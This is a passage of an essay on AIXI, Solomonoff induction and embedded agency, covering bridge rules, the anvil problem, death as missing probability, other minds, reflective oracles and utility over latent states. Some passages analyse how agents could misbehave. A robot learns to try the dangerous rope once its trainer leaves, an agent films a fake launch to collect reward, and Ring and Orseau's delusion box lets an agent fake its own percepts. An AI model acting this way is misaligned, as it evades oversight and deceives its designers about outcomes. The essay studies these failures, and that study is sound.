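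Giving a hypothesis less probability the more bits it needs to locate the observer also has an odd consequence when several observers have the same percepts. Suppose there are a million sealed rooms, each with an identical agent inside and a number on the outside of the door. Suppose also that the shortest way to pick out an agent is by its room number, in a standard code that takes 1 bit for room 1, 3 bits for rooms 2 and 3, 5 bits for rooms 4 to 7, and 39 bits for room 1,000,000. Each agent will then think there is about a 50% chance that it is in room 1, and if they all bet on being there at even odds, 999,999 of them will lose.

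A different code, with 20 bits for every room, would make all the rooms equally likely. Nothing the agents have seen favours one code over the other. The mistake is temporary, since an agent that opens its door can read the number, and even the agent in the last room loses only 39 bits. But until the door opens, an agent's beliefs about its location depend on how a programmer would write down the room numbers.

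### An example with 700 bits

To see how the length of a bridge rule affects learning, suppose the true physics takes 500 bits to write down and the true bridge rule takes 200. (These lengths are invented, and Hutter's guess for physics alone is much higher.) The true program is then 700 bits long, so by the regret bound the agent's total loss can exceed that program's by at most 700 bits, however long the agent observes.

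Suppose that a rival program describes a different world, with 550 bits of physics and a bridge rule of 100 bits. Its physics is longer than the true physics, but its total is only 650 bits. The agent therefore starts out favouring it by 2^50 to 1, or about a million billion to 1, and will keep doing so until the two programs predict different percepts.

How quickly the true program catches up with its rival depends on how sharply their predictions differ. If the rival prints definite bits, its first wrong bit eliminates it. If both programs give probabilities, catching up takes longer. Suppose a light comes on 90% of the time, and the true program gives this a probability of 90% while the rival gives it 50%. Each observation then favours the true program by about 0.53 bits on average, so it takes about 94 observations to cancel the rival's lead of 50 bits.

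### A towel over the camera

A bridge rule gives one small group of physical events a special status that short programs can exploit. For example, when every pixel in the camera turns black, the percept is extremely simple because the frame is all zeros, but the physical event is complicated because describing it requires mentioning a camera, its sensor and whatever is blocking the light.

A program with a bridge rule already computes each frame, so a short instruction can refer to the black frame. We can add an instruction to any such program that doubles the strength of gravity after the first frame of zeros. If this takes 20 bits, the agent gives the altered program about a millionth of the original's weight. A hypothesis that described the world without singling out any camera would need to specify this camera from scratch to include the same exception. If that took another 200 bits,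 the exception would take 220 bits instead of 20, and the agent could practically ignore it.

The agent therefore privileges the observer. It has to take slightly seriously the idea that gravity might change when its camera is covered, even though covering a camera should not make anyone less sure about gravity. It also has to consider similar ideas about events like the first white frame or the first frame that exactly repeats an earlier one. This objection is one of the motives for infra-Bayesian physicalism, a rival theory whose hypotheses give the agent's sensors no special role.

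The usual reply is that the loss is fixed and the agent soon incurs all of it. Once a frame has gone black and gravity has stayed the same, the agent has ruled out the programs that predicted otherwise. Its total loss from all such false predictions counts towards the same limit of 700 bits, about a hundred-thousandth of one webcam frame.

This is a good reply for prediction, but the limit doesn't carry over to action. Suppose a door opens only to a 20-bit password, and a wrong attempt gives no hint of the right one. A predictor that watches somebody try passwords will lose only about 20 bits more than a program that contains the password, because it can confidently predict failure almost every time. An agent trying to get through the door may need a million attempts. A practical learner that has to search for its bridge rule could be in the same position, since each extra bit can double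 the number of candidates.

Bits of loss don't measure harm either, because a program with a millionth of the weight can still determine AIXI's action if enough reward is at stake. If the action is irreversible, the agent can't benefit from learning that the program was wrong.

### The anvil problem

A bridge rule also has to cover the observer's state. Some changes of state are easy to include. The stuck camera described earlier needed only 5 extra bits, and a program can also compute a world in which a cable breaks and the agent's commands stop having any effect. The broken cable corresponds to Chisholm's paralysed person, who seems to reach for a doorknob while the arm stays still. Damage to the part of the machine that predicts and chooses is harder to include.

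When AIXI plans, it assumes that it will choose each later action by the same rule, as the one with the highest expected reward. Its hypotheses cover only how the environment responds to its actions, so none of them can describe a future in which it chooses differently. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the body. The paper compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect to be part of the game.

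Critics of AIXI illustrate the danger with a robot that runs an approximation of AIXI and stands under an anvil hanging from a rope. If the robot pulls the rope, the anvil will crush its computer. All of the robot's percepts come from times when the computer was working, so it has never had an example of being crushed. The critics worry that it will expect percepts to keep arriving as before, and may pull the rope to see if that brings a reward.

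One proposed solution is to include programs that halt, so that the end of the output can represent the end of the agent. The critics answer that this won't help, because the agent has no reason to favour such programs. For any program that prints the data so far and then stops, a shorter one prints the same data and carries on in the same way.

This answer is right about programs that merely continue a pattern, since a program that repeats 01 forever would need an extra instruction to make it stop. It is less convincing about programs that simulate a world. Suppose the bridge rule reads the voltages on a certain chip, and an anvil in the simulation crushes the chip. The program will keep computing those voltages, and its output may turn to zeros or noise without any extra instruction.

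Many bridge rules agree as long as the chip is intact. One might read the voltages at a certain place, another might switch to the nearest working camera if the first breaks, and a third might repeat the last good frame forever. The robot's data fit all these rules equally well, so what the robot expects after the anvil falls depends on which rule is shortest, which depends partly on the choice of universal machine.

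Defenders of AIXI reply that the robot can learn about its own body by watching it. When it writes on paper, it sees its hand move. It can trace the wires from the hand back to a computer, and it can see what happens to other robots when anvils fall on them. If it controls several machines, it will notice that it loses both percepts and influence wherever one breaks. They conclude that a short program that accounts for all of this will contain a fairly good model of the robot's hardware, except possibly the component that produces and stores its commands.

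That exception matters because it is the component under the anvil. A program that models the robot's computer has two possible sources for each arm movement: the command the agent supplies as input and the command the simulated computer calculates. These match while the computer is intact. After an anvil crushes the computer, a program that uses the simulated computer's command will predict that the arm goes limp, while one that uses the input will predict that the arm keeps moving as directed. A careful robot might test these hypotheses by making a small, reversible change to its own wiring, provided that the change doesn't also corrupt its record of the commands it gave. Without such a test, the choice between the hypotheses again depends on program length.

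Trainers could also punish the robot whenever it goes near the rope. This might keep it safe for a while, but it would learn to avoid the punishment rather than the anvil. If it noticed that punishments come only when a trainer is in the room, it might try the rope after the trainer left.

The ideal agent, AIXI, faces a further obstacle because it is harder to compute than any of the environments it considers, so no program in its mixture can contain an exact copy of it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment might contain a second AIXI, the true environment isn't among the first one's hypotheses. The best-known computable version of AIXI has a similar problem, because it considers only programs up to a certain length and running time and takes far longer to run than any of them.

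Wyeth and Hutter favour a variant called reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses can use an oracle, an imaginary device that solves problems no ordinary program can. The agent and its hypotheses are then equally hard to compute, so a world that contains the agent can be one of the hypotheses. The variant still has unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

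### Missing probability as a chance of death

AIXI's mathematics already contains something that could represent death. Some programs print a finite number of bits and then run forever without printing any more. Suppose three programs are left, with weights of 6, 3 and 1, and the first will print 0 next, the second 1, and the third nothing. The next bit is then 0 with probability 60% and 1 with probability 30%, and the remaining 10% is assigned to neither. Solomonoff's formula for the next bit, as given in the first section, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, but AIXI's formula does not.

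In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. AIXI chooses each action in response to a history that ends in a percept, so an agent that gets no percept can't act again. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent will act as if the missing probability were its chance of entering a permanent state with zero reward. It doesn't need an explicit concept of death to take the risk into account.

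An example from Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how this can make an agent careful. One action always brings a reward of 1. The other brings a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that no percept, and so no reward, ever comes again. The reward at the first step is multiplied by 1/2, at the second by 1/4, and so on. Always taking the safe action is then worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. Always taking the risky one is worth 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, which is 2/3.

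This caution depends on rewards being positive. An agent that expects a reward of 0.2 at each of ten steps prefers the total of 2 to the 0 it would get by dying. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, the same ten steps are worth −8, and the agent will prefer death. In most models of learning from rewards, a shift like this doesn't change the agent's behavior. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if all rewards are zero or more, and will seek it if they are all negative.

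An agent that has to learn about its environment also becomes overconfident that it will survive. Suppose it gives equal weight to a safe world and to one in which it has a 10% chance of dying at each step. At first, it estimates the risk at 5%. The chance of surviving 20 steps in the dangerous world is only 12%, so if the agent survives that long, the weight of that world falls to about 11%. The agent then estimates the risk at about 1%, even if the true figure is 10%. Martin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to zero as it survives, however dangerous its world is.

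People who survive a series of risks can make the same mistake, but they can correct it by looking at what happened to others. AIXI may not be able to correct it this way. For each dangerous world, the proof uses a safe twin in which the same percepts come in the same proportions but never stop. Both worlds therefore predict the same sights of crushed robots, so seeing more of them won't help the agent tell whether it is mortal too.

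The agent becomes overconfident only about risks it has repeatedly taken and survived. If jumping off a cliff means certain death and AIXI never jumps, its experience gives it no reason to think that jumping is safe.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the real chance of death. Probability is missing because the mixture has to include programs that stop printing, since no algorithm can separate them from those that don't. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to treat the missing part as total ignorance. On that reading, a program that prints nothing more has failed to make a prediction, and the agent should consider every way of dividing the missing 10% among the possible percepts.

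The two readings can lead to different choices. Suppose that rewards range from −1 to 0 and only one step remains. Waiting brings a certain reward of −0.5. If the agent presses a button, programs with 90% of the weight predict a reward of −0.5, and the rest print nothing. If printing nothing means death, the remaining 10% counts as a reward of 0, so pressing is worth −0.45 and the agent presses. If it means ignorance and the agent assumes the worst, the remaining 10% counts as a reward of −1, so pressing is worth −0.55 and the agent waits. The two readings agree when the lowest possible reward is zero.

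A result in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* counts against the death reading, at least for a modified agent. To make AIXI part of its own world, Wyeth and Hutter use one mixture to predict its actions and percepts together as a single string. They test the mixture on a simple world in which each percept repeats the action before it. For some sequences of actions, none of them computable, the mixture never comes to reliably assign high probability to the right percept. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 removes this failure.

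The mixture is therefore losing probability, not predicting the wrong percept. If the missing probability is read as the chance of death, the agent would repeatedly see a substantial chance of dying in a world that only echoes its actions. Nobody knows whether such an agent would ever choose one of these sequences, but the result shows that probability can go missing where there is no danger.

### Doorknobs and bridge rules

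Chisholm's cases and the agent's bridge rules depend on the same facts about perception, but the agent doesn't face the translator's regress. Bridge rules don't have to be purely sensory, so they can mention fingers, chips and lamps, and accounting for an unusual observer only takes some extra bits.

Sellars's argument about the perceiver's body is a closer match than Chisholm's, because a bridge rule is the kind of physical description that Sellars thought nobody could leave out. The programs of percept-predicting agents can't get from physics to percepts without describing a perceiver, so these agents don't show that Sellars was wrong. They show only that a predictor can use such a description, which Sellars thought a phenomenalist could not do.

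The anvil problem goes beyond Chisholm's examples. People who are numb or paralysed can still reason about their condition, and people can even plan for times when they will reason badly. Someone going to a party may hand over the car keys beforehand because they expect to make poor decisions after a few drinks. AIXI could learn that drink stops its arms from following its commands, and it might give up the keys for that reason. But if drink affected its judgement instead, its arms would still follow its commands. Its records would show only that it had given some bad commands, and it plans on the assumption that it will never choose badly in future.

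## Other minds inside a single agent's predictions

AIXI's hypotheses leave out the part of the machine that makes its decisions, so AIXI has no full description of itself to compare with other agents. Phenomenalists had the opposite difficulty, since each was sure only of their own experiences and had to explain how a statement could be about anyone else's.

### Your pain and my experience

Suppose you burn your hand on a pan. A translational phenomenalist who allows only my experiences takes "The pan is hot" to mean roughly that I would feel heat if I seemed to touch it. "You are in pain" then has to mean that I see you wince and hear you shout, and would see and hear more of the same if I stayed. But you might hide the pain completely, and an actor might wince and shout without any pain. Also, when you say "I am in pain" and I say "You are in pain", we attribute the same thing to you,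 so our statements ought to be true or false together. On this view, however, your statement is about your pain and mine is about how your face and voice appear to me.

The phenomenalist can instead count everybody's experiences as basic and treat the pan as a pattern in all of them. "You are in pain" then means what it seems to mean. But Hume's argument, the main one for phenomenalism, was about what people can learn from experience, and each person has only their own. If the argument rules out a hidden table behind the brown appearance, it seems to rule out a hidden pain behind another person's wince. If phenomenalists make an exception for the pain, realists can ask for the same for the table.

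In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer defined other people's experiences in terms of how their bodies behave, and ultimately in terms of what an observer senses. By 1940 he argued instead that it is only a contingent fact that an experience belongs to one person's history and not another's, so there is no contradiction in supposing that I had the pain you had. He came to doubt this too, but in a 1953 essay, *One's Knowledge of Other Minds*, he defended the related idea that a statement like "The person who touched the pan at noon is in pain" does not identify the speaker, and that it is logically possible for the speaker to fit the description.

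Ayer's later view explains how I can understand a statement about your pain, but gives me little evidence that the statement is true. If I touch the pan myself, I learn only that it hurts me. I then have to argue by analogy that it hurts you, which means generalising to billions of people from a single case.

Pelczar avoids the first option because his theory assumes that conscious experience does not reduce to anything else, including behaviour. He takes physical things to be potentials for anybody's experience, not only one's own. He gives the example of two people playing catch. As the ball looks smaller to one, it looks larger to the other. The ordinary explanation is that the ball is moving away from one player's eyes and towards the other's, that light from it covers less of one retina and more of the other, and that certain brain states go with certain visual experiences. Pelczar accepts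 this explanation and adds only that the ball, the eyes and the brains are themselves potentials for experience.

This is a good reply to the charge that phenomenalists can't make sense of two people seeing one ball. It leaves open what evidence we have that other people have experiences, because Pelczar holds that the link between brain states and experiences is at most a law of nature. A world could contain both players' bodies, moving just as they do, without any experience in it. Pelczar also admits that phenomenalists, like dualists, are under some pressure to deny that experiences cause behaviour. They can say that one brain state causes both a person's pain and their shout, so the shout is still a sign of pain. But I can check that connection only in my own case. Phenomenalists are then no worse off than dualists, but they lose some of the advantage Bolender claimed for them over realists,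 because nobody else can check that you are in pain by having your pain.

Pelczar's earlier book, *Sensorama*, went further. According to Simon's review, it treats selves as logical constructions, along with space, time and everything in them. The theory then gives my experiences no special place, although they are the only ones I have as evidence when I decide whether to believe it.

### A program with a town in it

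The online post *Solomonoff’s solipsism* states the objection mathematically, putting the probability that solipsism is false at zero. Its author later edited the post to limit this claim to deterministic computers. The commenter who had pointed out the difference between a model and its predictions replied that the edit misses the point, since deterministic and nondeterministic machines can compute the same functions.

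The commenter is right. A program can simulate a town of 1,000 people and print what one of them sees. If the program numbers the residents, specifying whose view to print takes about 10 bits. The other 999 people are still in the simulation. The post answers that any larger reality is an add-on that appears nowhere in Solomonoff induction itself. That answer mixes up three questions: whether other people can occur in a hypothesis, whether including them helps the predictor, and whether anything in the hypothesis marks them as having minds.

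A hypothesis can include other people if a computer could simulate them, and including them often makes the program shorter. Suppose a camera in a kitchen records a flatmate who has ten habits that change after a bad night, such as drinking coffee instead of tea and forgetting to shut the fridge. It takes 40 bits of code to work out from the noises at night how badly the flatmate slept, and 8 bits to connect the result to one habit. Ten separate rules that each repeat the calculation would take 480 bits. A program that works out the result once and uses it ten times takes only 120, so it starts with 2^360 times as much weight. This shorter program contains a number that rises after bad nights and affects all ten habits, much as tiredness does.

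The predictor has a reason to include this number only because the flatmate affects its percepts. The reason is weaker for a stranger on another continent. A program that computes a whole planet from simple laws will include the stranger anyway, as it would include Yudkowsky's photon. An agent with less data might predict better with a program that computes only the kitchen.

Nothing in the program marks the number as tiredness that somebody feels. Functionalists, who think that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, might say that a detailed enough simulation of the flatmate would be tired. Pelczar would say that playing the role doesn't settle whether there is any feeling. Solomonoff's formula is compatible with both views because they agree about every percept. Whether the number represents felt tiredness is a hard case of a more general dispute over whether a program's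 latent state is about anything at all.

The formula doesn't mark the agent's own percepts as experiences either. A person who argues by analogy infers other people's pain from their own, which they are certain of, but the predictor has no such case from which to infer other minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes a "thin" sceptical problem, which people face in everyday life, from a "thick" one that leads to solipsism. In the kitchen, the thin problem is whether the flatmate is tired or only pretending. A percept-predicting agent can handle that well, because the two possibilities lead to different behaviour sooner or later. It has no way to express the thick problem, which is whether the flatmate has a mind.

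### Agents as powerful as the predictor

One commenter on the post says that a Solomonoff inductor can't model itself, which is "almost the opposite of solipsism", and that it can't model another Solomonoff inductor either. People may well be computable, and if so, AIXI's hypotheses can include them, but none of those hypotheses can compute a second AIXI.

Giving the hypotheses more computing power doesn't solve this. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that if every program can consult an oracle, there is still no program in the larger set that can compute the best predictor for that set. A stronger oracle can compute that predictor, but it also enlarges the set, and no program in the new set can compute the new best predictor. This holds for every oracle that gives definite answers.

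Game theorists had met the same difficulty. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever and use Bayesian reasoning to learn each other's strategies. If each player gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others will actually do, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategy. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in the set the others are using.

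*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example that shows why large sets are hard to find. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player can choose to cooperate until a certain round or until the other defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. One further strategy never defects first. A player who is unsure which of these strategies the other is using does best to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect. That strategy is already in the set, so both players have a grain of truth. If we add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the set.

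Leike and colleagues solve the general problem with a reflective oracle. A program can ask the oracle whether a given program, which may use the same oracle, will print 1 with a probability above some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but may answer at random if it equals p.

Without the random answers, a program could create a paradox by querying the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to print 1 than 0, and then printing whichever is less likely according to the oracle.

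| Chance that the oracle says 1 is more likely | Chance that the program prints 1 | Answer the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | always 0 |
| 70% | 30% | always 0 |
| 50% | 50% | any, including a random one |
| 20% | 80% | always 1 |

Only the third row is consistent. An oracle that had to give definite answers would have no consistent answer for this program, but a reflective oracle can answer randomly.

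Agents can use the same oracle to make decisions. Suppose an agent expects a total reward of 0.7 from one action and 0.5 from another, on a scale from 0 to 1. It writes a program that prints 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2, which is 0.6, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. The answer is yes, so the agent takes the first action. If the expected rewards were equal, the oracle could answer at random, which would make the agent's choice random too.

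Leike and colleagues consider the set of all environments that programs with this oracle can compute, and prove that the best Bayesian agent for that set is also computable with the oracle. The set therefore contains environments that include other agents of the same kind. The oracle also reassigns the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as a chance of death.

No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. A program can produce a series of guesses that settle on the right answers, but nobody can tell when they have settled. An agent that uses a reflective oracle is as much an ideal as AIXI, although its hypotheses can include agents as powerful as itself.

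An agent whose hypotheses include the other agents can still respond poorly to them. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two rounds in three but could win every round by always playing heads. The second wins one round in three but could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither changes, because each initially assigned a high probability to getting zero reward forever if it departed from its habit. The true situation is among their hypotheses, but they never try the actions that would reveal it.

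Agents can escape this by using Thompson sampling, where they pick a hypothesis at random, with probability given by its current weight, and act for a while as if it were true. Agents that do this approach a Nash equilibrium even if they didn't know at the start which game they were playing. They don't necessarily cooperate, though. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that two of these agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma might defect forever, since that is also an equilibrium.

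The 2016 paper focused on unknown games and did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, 2025) supplies that proof. It shows that ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game also approach an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising because some equilibria require players to randomise, and Bayesian reasoning does not require them to.

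Kusum extends the method to cases in which only part of the data follows a rule. Suppose an adversary chooses questions in a way that no program can predict, and someone else answers each one by a simple rule. In the simplest version, the odd bits are the questions and each even bit repeats the one before. As with the world that only echoes an agent's actions, ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this pattern unless it rescales its probabilities. Kusum's predictor succeeds because, with a reflective oracle, one of its own hypotheses predicts the answers perfectly and copies the predictor's forecasts for the questions. If this hypothesis takes 20 bits to describe, the predictor's total loss can exceed the hypothesis's by at most 20 bits. Both have the same loss on the questions, and the hypothesis has none on the answers, so the predictor loses at most 20 bits on all the answers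 together. This is a more realistic way to learn about other people, who are often predictable in a few respects and unpredictable in the rest.

### An argument from analogy for machines

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines reflective oracles with agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each agent's hypotheses describe whole universes that contain the agent, so what it learns about its own behaviour can be evidence about how other agents behave. The preference for short programs strengthens this connection between its behaviour and theirs.

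Suppose an agent's decision procedure takes 1,000 bits to describe. Describing two agents with unrelated procedures of that length takes 2,000 bits, while describing two copies takes 1,000 bits plus perhaps 20 to specify that there is a second one, so a universe with two copies starts with 2^980 times as much weight. The paper proves more generally that a Solomonoff-style prior always makes an agent's own behaviour informative about its environment. It also gives ordinary reasons to expect similar agents, such as several AI systems being built from one base model, or agents separately arriving at the same solution to a task.

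Whether an agent treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice can change what it does. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between two copies, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. An agent that treats its choice as evidence expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that considers only what its choice causes will defect, because defecting brings more points whatever the copy does.

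The reasoning resembles the argument from analogy, and it answers the objection that the argument generalises from one case. The agent doesn't need many examples of minds like its own if hypotheses in which other agents resemble it are shorter. It can use data to correct this assumption when another agent turns out to be different. But the conclusion covers only how the other agent decides and behaves. An agent with no evidence that it has feelings can't use the analogy to conclude that its copy has them.

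### A shared world built from separate observers

Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, argues that Algorithmic Idealism implies a shared world. On this theory, a self state's next bit follows algorithmic probability as a law of nature. The theory might seem to be pure solipsism because it starts from the question of what an observer will experience next and doesn't assume an external world.

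The first step is to explain why one observer would seem to live in a world at all. In the bit model, the version in which self states are strings of bits, Müller shows that for any computable process that generates bits, the observer's chances will come to match that process with probability at least 2^(−K), where K is the length of the process's shortest description. If they match, the observer can treat the process as an external world. Simple worlds are favoured, since the minimum probability is 2^100 times as large for a process whose shortest description is 400 bits as for one whose shortest description is 500 bits. But the theorem alone doesn't show that an observer will probably end up in a simple world, because the minimum probabilities for all processes may add up to much less than 1.

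The second step brings in other people. Suppose my world contains a body that I call Bob, whose brain encodes a certain self state. My physics gives a third-person chance that the record in Bob's brain will next show a sunrise. Müller's theory also gives a first-person chance, based only on that self state, that whoever is in it will see a sunrise next. In ordinary physics the two chances must be equal, because Bob's experience is just something that happens in my world, but Müller has to show that they match.

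The first-person and third-person chances match if Bob's self state contains enough information for a universal method of induction to work out the laws of my world and Bob's place in it. Müller compares this with giving scientists a complete description of the Earth at one moment. From the fossils, films and astronomical photographs in it, they could infer a great deal about physics and the Earth's surroundings, and so predict what the Earth would do next. A full description of an adult's brain might likewise contain enough information. In the bit model, it is a theorem that if my world is computable, the first-person chances converge to the third-person ones as Bob acquires more bits, with probability 1 under my world's chances. The theorem assumes that Bob never forgets anything. Müller considers this assumption unrealistic and is trying to remove it.

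When the two chances match, Müller says somebody is "really at home" in Bob's body. If I hug Bob and my physics predicts that Bob's brain will record a hug, the observer in Bob's self state will probably feel one.

First-person and third-person chances can differ when a self state contains too little information. Suppose Bob's whole state is 0101 and the four programs in the first section's toy table are the only ones. The first-person chance that the next bit is 0 is then 16/17, or about 94%. But if a device in my world stores this string and I have set it to add a 1, the third-person chance of a 1 is 100%, while the first-person chance is about 6%. The real theory gives no such figures for so short a string, because it counts a result as a prediction only if it holds for every choice of universal machine.

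Müller calls a body whose two chances differ a "probabilistic changeling", after the folk tale of a child whom demons swap for another. One example starts with Charlie, a simulated person in a simple world running on your computer. At first, Charlie's state is rich enough that the two chances match. Then you interfere by putting a giant pink rabbit next to Charlie's house. On your screen, Charlie will almost certainly be astonished. But Charlie's self state just before the rabbit appears is the same as it would have been without your interference, so the first-person chances are the same too. The observer you knew as Charlie will probably go on living in a world with no rabbit. The astonished person on the screen remembers Charlie's whole life and is, according to Müller, just as conscious as Charlie was, but Charlie was very unlikely to become that person.

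For the same reason, Müller holds that switching off a simulation that nobody interferes with doesn't end the lives of the people in it. Their next states depend on their present ones, and the computer only displays those states.

Boltzmann brains, which form briefly by chance in a very large universe, are another example. Suppose an ordinary brain and a Boltzmann brain encode exactly the same self state. The ordinary brain will see the room it is in, while the Boltzmann brain will soon dissolve into chaos, so the first-person chances can't match both. Induction extends the regularities in the remembered past, so the chances match the ordinary brain's future and the Boltzmann brain is the changeling, however many Boltzmann brains there are.

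Müller rejects the charge of solipsism by arguing that all possible self states exist as mathematical objects, so his theory has no single privileged observer. Like the phenomenalist's second option, this in effect counts everybody's states as basic. It replaces the old doubt about whether there is anybody behind Bob's face with a doubt about whether the observer I have known as Bob will go on to have the experiences I see Bob's body reporting. Bob's testimony can't settle this, since a different observer who had taken his place would also claim to be Bob.

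*Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), an updated version of Müller's article in *Foundations of Physics*, replies that the success of the theory's public predictions would be evidence for its private ones, which nobody else can check. This evidence is weak, because the theory agrees with existing physics about ordinary experiments, so a physicalist who thinks that switching off the computer ends Charlie's life can claim the same successes. A better argument for the theory is that it tries to derive a lawful world, which physicists usually assume, though the bit model is only a first version.

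The theory also gets no further than Ayer and Pelczar did on the feeling of pain. In a set of slides also called *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller limits the theory to "speakable" observations, those that an observer could report, and excludes questions such as whether your red feels like my red. If the two chances match, I can infer that the observer in your self state will probably register a burn when I see you touch the pan, but not what the burn feels like to you.

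## Valuing what the agent will never perceive

AIXI can be almost certain that other people exist and still have no reason to help them. Its formula adds up rewards, and rewards are percepts, so somebody else's happiness counts only if it affects AIXI's future rewards. Rob Bensinger calls this "preference solipsism". Unlike an ordinary solipsist, a preference solipsist may have no doubt that other people exist, but it values only its own states for their own sake. Bensinger adds that this isn't a mistake by AIXI's own standards, whereas dropping an anvil on its own computer would be. It is a problem for people who want to use AIXI to achieve something other than AIXI's rewards.

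When two programs always print the same frames, a predictor's forecasts don't depend on how it divides the weight between them. But if one program contains a million happy people and the other contains none, the division may matter a great deal to an agent deciding whether to help those people.

### Three kinds of utility

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The functions in the table take different inputs. Here a stands for an action, e for a percept, h for the whole history of actions and percepts, and z for the latent states that a program q goes through.

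| Kind of utility | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over percepts | u(e₁ … e_m) | The total reward received |
| Over histories | u(h), where h = a₁e₁ … a_m e_m | The total reward, plus 5 if the agent ever presses a certain button |
| Over latent states | u_q(h, z) | The number of happy people in the world that q computes |

AIXI assigns utility to its percepts. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), a mathematical paper about such agents, calls this perhaps its most questionable philosophical assumption. It compares this to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than about the family and friends themselves.

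In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter let AIXI maximise any continuous function of its history, and prove that a best policy exists for any such function. Roughly, a function is continuous if events late enough in a history make almost no difference to its value. To show why they need this condition, they imagine an agent that gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, so it gets 1/2 at step 2 and 99/100 at step 100. Waiting one more step always earns more, but an agent that never presses the button gets nothing, so no policy is best.

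These functions can also give a value to a history that breaks off. Suppose an agent uses its last battery power to press a button that launches a rescue ship, and receives no further percepts. Standard AIXI would count only the rewards up to that point, but a function of histories could give this history a value of 99 because it includes the button press. The function still has to give the same value to any two worlds that produce the same history, so it can't favour the worlds in which the ship arrives.

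### A colony beyond the horizon

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky describes a ship that leaves for a distant supercluster at nearly the speed of light. By the time the people on board have set up a colony, the expansion of the universe will prevent any message from getting back. He asks whether the launch would be worth the effort purely for the sake of the people who will live there.

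In a numerical version of this case, an agent can give up 1 unit of value to send a supply ship after the colonists, and the supplies will add 100 units of value if the colony survives. In some of the agent's programs the colony continues to exist, and in others it vanishes once it is out of reach. Both kinds of program print the same percepts, but as with the photon, the programs in which the colony vanishes need an extra 20-bit rule.

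An agent with utility over percepts loses 1 unit by sending the supplies, whichever program is right. It therefore always refuses, however much good the supplies would do.

An agent with utility over latent states gives the colony's survival odds of 2^20 to 1, which is a probability of 1,048,576/1,048,577. The expected value of sending the supplies is then:

100 × 1,048,576/1,048,577 − 1 ≈ 98.9999.

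So this agent sends them. The other agent's designers might try to get the same result by giving it a reward of 5 whenever its camera shows a launch. But that agent might also be able to film a fake launch with a model rocket, for a penalty of 0.1.

| Option | Utility over percepts | The same, with a reward of 5 for seeing a launch | Utility over latent states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
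| Send the supplies | −1 | 4 | 98.9999 |
| Film a fake launch | −0.1 | 4.9 | −0.1 |

With the extra reward, the agent prefers the real launch to doing nothing, but it prefers the fake to both.

The agent that values latent states has a weakness that a predictor doesn't, because its choices can depend on program weights that no percept will ever correct. It sends the supplies if it gives the colony more than a 1% chance of surviving. On a different universal machine, the programs in which the colony vanishes might be 7 bits shorter than the others instead of 20 bits longer. The odds would then be 128 to 1 against survival, sending the supplies would be worth about −0.22, and the agent would refuse. It could abandon one colony after another without ever finding out that it was wrong.

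Very large stakes are also a danger. Yudkowsky mentions demons who, somewhere nobody can check, will torture an astronomical number of victims if you ever say the word "Niblick". Suppose a program with these demons is 100 bits longer than one without them, and there are 10^40 victims who count for 1 unit each. The expected loss from saying the word is then about 8 billion units, and the agent will accept almost any ordinary loss to avoid saying it. Yudkowsky can't think of a case in which this would trouble people in practice. An upper limit on utility would protect the agent, but once the total was near the limit, saving more people would add almost no utility.

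Despite these problems, many people seem to value things they will never perceive. A commenter on the essay imagines a box that tortures a person for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. Nobody outside could ever detect the suffering, but the commenter still thinks it would be bad.

### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described cases like the fake launch in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagine a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. With each action, the agent can send the box a short program that changes the world's output into whatever percept the agent likes. Ring and Orseau ask which kinds of agent would use the box.

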